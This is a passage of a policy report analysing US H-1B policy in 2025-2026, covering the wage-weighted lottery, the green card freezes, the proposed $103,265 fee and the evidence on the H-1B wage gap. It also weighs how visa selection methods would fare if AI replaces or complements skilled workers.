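### A draw weighted by wage level

DHS replaced the purely random H-1B draw with a weighted one in December 2025, and USCIS first used it for fiscal 2027. The weight depends on how the offered salary compares with the four prevailing-wage levels for that occupation and area. A registration at the lowest level enters the draw once, and one at the highest level enters four times. When DHS proposed the change in September 2025, it estimated the odds from earlier registrations.

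| Wage level | Times entered | Estimated chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| I (entry level) | 1 | 15% |
| II | 2 | 31% |
| III | 3 | 46% |
| IV (fully competent) | 4 | 61% |

A random draw would have given everyone about a 30 percent chance. The estimated chances rise in exact proportion to the number of entries, but someone who has already won gains nothing from further entries, so the true advantage of level IV is probably a little smaller. Registrations fell by almost 40 percent in the first weighted draw, which should have raised the chances at every level.

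The levels compare a worker's pay with that of others in the same occupation and area. A highly paid computer support specialist can therefore be four times as likely to be selected as a newly graduated research scientist, even if the scientist earns more. Employers also gain from filing a job under an occupation with a lower pay scale, since the same salary then counts as a higher level.

The administration cites several results of the first weighted draw as signs of success. Large IT outsourcing companies registered 2,055 people, down from 24,946. About 46 percent of registrations were at level III or IV, and the share entered under the extra cap for US master's degrees rose from 45.1 to 66.1 percent.

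The master's share rose mostly because employers registered fewer people who hadn't studied in the United States. If total registrations fell by 40 percent, employers now register 60 people for every 100 they used to. About 40 of those 60 have US master's degrees, down from 45, and about 20 don't, down from 55. The $100,000 payment would have this effect, because graduates of American universities are usually in the country already. The new draw might have it too. Both began before the registrations for fiscal 2027, so the figures can't separate their effects.

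The fall at the outsourcing companies also continues an older decline, as their approvals had already dropped by more than half in the decade before the payment. Nasscom, India's IT industry body, attributes the change to companies relying less on the visa, according to Reuters' *US freezes green card applications from Microsoft, major IT firms* (2026).

American graduates have not clearly benefited so far. Legal 500 notes that unemployment among recent college graduates went from 5.8 percent in September 2025 to 5.7 percent in June 2026, while the share in jobs that don't need a degree rose slightly. A large effect was unlikely by then because USCIS still filled the cap, so the measures mostly changed who received visas, and winners of the new draw couldn't start work until October 2026.

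### Layoffs and green cards

With the September 2026 extension, Trump also ordered officials to consider whether a company applying for H-1B workers has laid off staff in the past year or plans to lay off US workers in similar jobs. Layoffs don't lead to automatic refusal, according to IANS. According to the order, technology employers that sought H-1B workers made between 800,000 and 1.3 million layoffs from 2022 to 2026. But a company can cut sales staff while hiring chip designers, so comparing layoffs with H-1B hiring is informative only where the jobs are similar.

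The government has also acted against employers over the search for US workers that the green card process requires. In April 2026 the Justice Department sued the data-software company Cloudera, alleging that its broken recruitment process kept qualified Americans from applying and that it then certified that none were available. The Department of Labor stopped processing the company's applications for 180 days, according to the department's *US departments of Labor, Justice announce enforcement actions against Cloudera Inc* (2026).

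On October 8 the department went further and stopped accepting or processing applications from Microsoft and the IT companies Cognizant, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCL and Capgemini. Reuters reports that the freeze also covers some filings by Adobe. Vice President JD Vance said the freeze would last "as long as it needs to".

Vance singled out Microsoft for laying off 6,000 American workers in a year when it benefited from 6,300 H-1B visas and nearly 3,000 green cards. Microsoft replied that about 80 percent of its H-1B applications in the last fiscal year were for people it already employed. If the 6,300 visas had the same mix, about 1,300 were for new hires. The company also says it pays H-1B employees the same as others in comparable jobs.

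The Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling, said that the suspended companies had sought almost three million foreign workers since 2009. They received about 230,000 H-1B approvals and 100,000 labor certifications. The three million figure is probably a count of positions on labor condition applications, many of which never lead to a petition.

The complaint about recruitment has some merit whether or not these companies did anything wrong, because an employer that already has a foreign worker in the job hopes that nobody suitable will apply. But freezing all of a company's applications also stops the honest ones. The freeze does the most harm to employees near the six-year H-1B limit, who may have to find another sponsor or leave the country because of a dispute between the government and their employer.

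### A fee on every capped visa

In August 2026 DHS proposed a second charge that would be harder to avoid. Employers would pay $103,265 with every petition under the cap, wherever the worker lives. Universities and other exempt employers mostly wouldn't pay it. If the courts also revive the $100,000 payment, a company could owe more than $203,000 in government charges for an engineer hired from abroad.

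DHS arrived at the amount by dividing $8.78 billion of immigration costs by 85,000 petitions. Those costs exceed all of USCIS's fiscal 2025 funding, which was $7.4 billion, because DHS also wants the charge to help fund immigration courts, border inspection, consulates and labor enforcement. DHS relies on a different law to avoid the weakness that defeated the first payment. This law lets it set fees to recover the full cost of deciding immigration cases, and allows some applicants to pay for others, such as asylum seekers who apply free. A court would have to decide whether it also allows DHS to charge this much to employers filing 85,000 petitions.

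The revenue also depends on demand staying high. If only 60,000 employers paid, the fee would raise $6.2 billion, leaving a gap of about $2.6 billion. In *Comment to DHS's NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265* (Shen, 2026), the Chamber of Commerce objects that DHS's forecast of 85,000 petitions comes from one computer simulation with assumed values for employers' willingness to pay. The Chamber contrasts that forecast with the drop of more than 90 percent in consular petitions after the first payment. But employers could avoid that payment by hiring people already in the country, so the drop overstates how many would refuse a charge on every capped visa. Neither DHS nor the Chamber has data on how employers respond to such a charge.

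The Chamber's argument about small firms is better supported. According to DHS's analysis, the fee would exceed 1 percent of annual revenue at 11,051 small organizations, or 76 percent of the small organizations that filed capped petitions in fiscal 2025. In the 2007 lottery, the benefits of winning were concentrated in firms with ten or fewer employees. A flat fee would therefore price out many of the firms for which the evidence of a benefit is strongest.

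### What a visa is worth to an employer

How many employers would pay for a visa depends partly on whether they save money by hiring foreign workers. Borjas estimated the 15 percent pay gap between H-1B workers and comparable natives by matching wage offers on H-1B petitions with census surveys.

If a native would earn $120,000 in a job, paying an H-1B worker 15 percent less saves $18,000 a year, or $108,000 over the six years the visa usually lasts. An employer could pay a $100,000 fee and still save $8,000 if the worker stayed the whole time. Borjas's model also allows for workers who quit, pay that rises, and differences in productivity and hiring costs. The revenue-maximizing range of $97,000 to $154,000 assumes that the number of employers wanting visas moderately exceeds the supply. Above that range, the government loses more from employers who drop out than it gains from those who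 stay. DHS's proposed fee is near the bottom of the range.

The economists He and Ozimek, and separately Michael Clemens, published critiques of the estimate. Borjas responded to these and other comments in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*. The revised estimate includes only natives who work for private firms, compares people within the same metropolitan area and industry, and uses survey data from all four years covered by the H-1B records. The table shows how the gap varies with the method.

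| Comparison | Gap between H-1B workers and natives |
|---|---|
| Revised main estimate | −15.5% |
| Natives surveyed in 2023 only | −17.6% |
| Adjusted for natives' longer time in the job | −12.6% |
| Recent arrivals who look like H-1B workers in survey data | More than −12% |
| Natives from another survey, the SIPP | About zero |

One dispute is about how to adjust for inflation. Prices rose quickly in these years, and a petition states a wage for a job that may start months later, while a survey asks about the past twelve months. Borjas converts each wage to constant dollars based on when the worker earned it. Some other methods halve the gap, but Borjas considers them wrong. His principle is sound, but much of the estimated gap depends on getting the dates right.

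Another problem is that an H-1B petition lists the pay for a worker's first year in a job, while many natives have had years of raises in theirs. Natives in their first year earn only 3.7 percent less than other natives, so Borjas estimates that the difference in tenure accounts for about three points of the gap.

The zero in the last row is harder to dismiss. Borjas argues that the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) understates natives' wages by 11 to 15 percent, which would make the true gap about that size. But the shortfall applies to wages in the survey as a whole. It could come from the survey missing some high earners or some workers altogether, in which case the wages of an ordinary software developer might be about right. The petitions may also exaggerate the gap by leaving out bonuses, which the census surveys ask about and which are large in technology companies.

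Borjas's check on people who look like H-1B workers uses the same survey for both groups instead of the petition data, and the pay gap is still more than 12 percent. The people who look like H-1B workers probably include some recent graduates on student work permission and some staff transferred from abroad by their companies, so this isn't a clean measure of H-1B pay either. Some gap seems likely, but 15 percent is better treated as the upper part of the range than as a settled figure.

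Whether employers would pay the fee depends heavily on the size of the pay gap. If the gap were 5 percent, the saving on the $120,000 job would be $36,000 over six years, and only employers who expected much better work from the foreign engineer would pay $103,265. A gap doesn't prove that employers exploit the visa, because H-1B workers may be in more junior jobs than natives of the same age with the same occupation code. But workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer are in a weak position to ask for higher pay.

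### How the methods respond to AI

Methods for choosing visa holders differ in how well they would work if AI changes skilled jobs. AI might make skilled workers more valuable, replace mainly junior workers, or replace most software and research labor. The table covers each method separately, though in practice countries combine them. The United States, for example, combines a cap with a weighted draw.

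| Method | AI complements skilled workers | AI replaces juniors | AI replaces most software and research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Turns away more valuable people each year | Admits as many people as before, with more seniors | Limits nothing once demand falls below it |
| Random draw | Treats a crucial hire like an ordinary one | Adjusts as employers enter fewer juniors | Admits almost everyone entered |
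| Wage ranking | Favors experienced people | Favors the people AI helps | Admits people whose high pay may not last |
| Flat fee | Becomes cheap relative to what workers add | Shuts out most of the remaining juniors | Stops most hiring |
| Auction | Price rises | Seniors' employers outbid the rest | Price falls toward zero |
| Shortage list | Adds new specialties late | Can't separate juniors from seniors | Keeps obsolete jobs until officials remove them |
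| Exceptional-talent route | Admits proven people without a quota | Little change | Admits the few people still needed |

Any method in which employers choose the worker adjusts somewhat to demand, because companies don't apply for people they have no use for. After the dot-com bust, they left more than half of the available H-1B places empty. But if the cap still fills every year, the value employers place on each worker can fall a lot without anyone seeing it, whereas in an auction the price would fall too.

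To compare an auction with a fee, suppose 200,000 employers each want one foreign graduate, and the most each would pay for a visa is spread evenly from $0 to $200,000. Suppose also that the number of employers rises to 400,000 if AI complements these workers and falls to 60,000 if it replaces most of them.

| | Now | AI complements | AI replaces most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction of 85,000 visas: price | $115,000 | $157,500 | $0 |
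| Auction of 85,000 visas: people admitted | 85,000 | 85,000 | 60,000 |
| $100,000 fee without a cap: people admitted | 100,000 | 200,000 | 30,000 |

The auction keeps the number of people steady while the price changes, whereas the fee keeps the price the same while the number varies by a factor of almost seven. A fee therefore suits a government that knows how much harm or benefit each additional worker brings and cares less about the total, while a capped auction suits one that worries about the total. Neither protects native developers much if AI replaces them, because the number of immigrants then hardly affects their pay in the wage model earlier in this report.

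Charging for visas also rewards employers for paying less. Suppose one company pays $90,000 to an engineer whose work is worth $130,000, and another pays $180,000 to an engineer whose work is worth $200,000. The first company gains $40,000 a year and the second gains $20,000, so the first can outbid the second in an auction, although its engineer produces less. Ranking by salary would choose the second. An auction would need strict wage rules to avoid favoring the employers who underpay most. Borjas expects a flat fee to make the H-1B workforce more skilled, because the fee is a smaller share of a high salary. A fee could have this effect and still favor employers who underpay.

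A one-off fee also works badly when nobody knows how long a job will last. Spread over six years, $103,265 is about $17,200 a year, or 19 percent of a $90,000 salary and 7 percent of a $250,000 one. Suppose the employer of the $90,000 worker thinks the job is equally likely to last all six years or to be taken over by an AI agent after two. The expected length falls to four years, and the fee rises to about $25,800 a year, or 29 percent of the salary. An annual charge that stops when the job ends would shift that risk to the government and discourage fewer employers from hiring a junior worker whose future they are unsure about.

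### Keeping room for future experts

Wage ranking is the best fit if AI replaces junior workers, because it moves visas toward the experienced people whom companies still want. For the same reason, it is the most likely to shut out future experts. A science or engineering graduate on student work permission can often enter three draws. At DHS's estimated odds, three attempts at wage level I give a 39 percent chance of winning at least once, compared with about 65 percent in the random draw. Graduates whose pay rises a level in that time would have better odds.

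A strict ranking, which fills places from the top salary level down, would be harsher on applicants at the lower levels. About 46 percent of registrations in the first weighted draw were at the top two levels. If there had been too few places for all of those registrations, a strict ranking would have selected nobody below level III.

A flat fee also falls mainly on beginners, and the exceptional-talent route requires achievements that few 25-year-olds have. AI may also weaken the evidence for that route, since applicants can cite publications and AI has made papers much easier to write. A random draw is best for young applicants, but it turns away many established people.

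The effect of shutting out recent graduates depends on how soon AI agents take over research and software work. If that happens within three years, a graduate shut out today would have had little time to become an expert. If it takes fifteen, a country that admits only senior people will have to keep recruiting them from the countries that trained them. Reserving some places for recent graduates and filling them by random draw would limit the damage if the three-year forecast is wrong. The extra American places for master's graduates don't do this, because the weighted draw applies to them too.

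Shortage lists, which ease immigration rules for occupations that lack workers, depend most on officials keeping up with the technology. The American list for green cards, Schedule A, has long covered mainly nurses and physical therapists. Even a list revised every year would struggle with software, where job ads for developers have recently increased while young developers have found it harder to get hired. A list could include developers without showing that the country needs only some of them.

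### Who bears the risk

If a visa holder's job disappears, the terms of the visa determine who bears the loss. Suppose a developer from India takes an American job at 28, and AI agents take over that work four years later. On an H-1B, the developer generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Going home offers some protection in an ordinary American recession, because Indian companies may still be hiring, but much less against AI, which employers in Bangalore can use too.

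With permanent residence, the same developer could retrain as a nurse, start a company or wait for the market to recover. The state then takes more of the risk. It may gain more than thirty years of work and taxes from someone who has adapted before, or support someone whose skills have lost their value. Most new permanent residents can't claim the main federal welfare benefits for five years, which limits the early cost to the federal government.

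Temporary visas let the government reverse its decision to admit workers. If the United States stopped issuing capped H-1Bs, the number of people on them would shrink to almost nothing within about six years, apart from those waiting for green cards. The ability to do this is worth more when the future is uncertain. But workers know their status can end, so those with offers elsewhere can ask for permanent status, and those who accept a temporary visa have less reason to buy a home or learn skills that are useful only in America.

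Recent American policy has added to the temporary worker's risk. In October 2026 the administration moved to end a policy under which officials relied on earlier approvals when extending H-1B status, according to India New England News' *Trump Administration Moves to End H-1B Extension Protections* (2026). Without that policy, a worker could lose permission after three years to keep doing the same job for the same employer. The green card freeze creates a similar risk for people who expected to become permanent residents.

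A middle course would start with a temporary visa and convert it to permanent residence after a set number of years of work, without requiring a particular employer's support. Conversion would shift the risk from the worker to the state. Giving people six months instead of 60 days to find another job would cost the state little and matter most to those whose occupation is changing quickly.

### Does AI remove the case for skilled immigration?

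Some American politicians and technology executives argue that AI weakens the case for high-skilled immigration. Employers brought in foreign programmers because they needed more code than Americans could write, and AI agents now write much of it. Young graduates are struggling to find work in occupations exposed to AI. They argue that admitting more people to those occupations helps companies at the expense of the Americans who most need a first job, and may leave the country with workers whose skills are obsolete. Those who hold this view often make an exception for rare talent.

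The strongest evidence for cutting skilled visas because of AI is the fall in junior hiring, though this evidence is weaker for graduate jobs than it looks from the headline numbers. Employers still filled the H-1B cap for fiscal 2027, so AI hasn't removed their demand for foreign workers. But that demand doesn't prove that the visas benefit the country, particularly if employers want foreign workers partly because they can pay them less.

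In the wage model, if AI can easily do developers' work, the benefits of admitting immigrant developers and of excluding them both shrink. The main remaining effects are the immigrants' own gains, the taxes they pay, the risk that they will need support later, and competition for the jobs that displaced developers move into. That competition, which the Norwegian builders' losses illustrate, is the best argument for limits in this case.

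The Trump administration's case rests more on employers' conduct than on AI. In the September 2026 proclamation, Trump argued that the $100,000 H-1B payment makes companies recruit only "the most highly-skilled and essential" foreign workers (Kulkarni, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*). A wage-weighted lottery serves that aim better than the payment did, because the payment exempted an entry-level programmer on a student visa but was charged in full for a senior engineer in London, unless USCIS granted a national-interest exception.

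Business groups want wider entry, or at least no new charges. The Chamber of Commerce notes that international students make up about 56 percent of enrollment in computer science master's programs at top American universities, and that many specialize in AI fields where companies report shortages. It also cites a study in which every 100 additional H-1B workers supported 183 more American jobs. The lottery evidence doesn't support an effect that large, since the most favorable of the main estimates is less than one additional job per visa, including the visa holder's own. The Chamber's better argument is that DHS treats foreign workers as replacements for Americans when many complement them, though AI could make the two groups more or less complementary.

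People who agree that 85,000 is the right number of visas can still disagree about whether the government or the winning employers should collect what the visas are worth. At the proposed fee, the government would collect almost $8.8 billion a year, enough to pay for retraining or wage insurance for the developers who lose most. DHS plans to spend the money on running the immigration system instead, so native developers would gain only if the fee kept competitors out.
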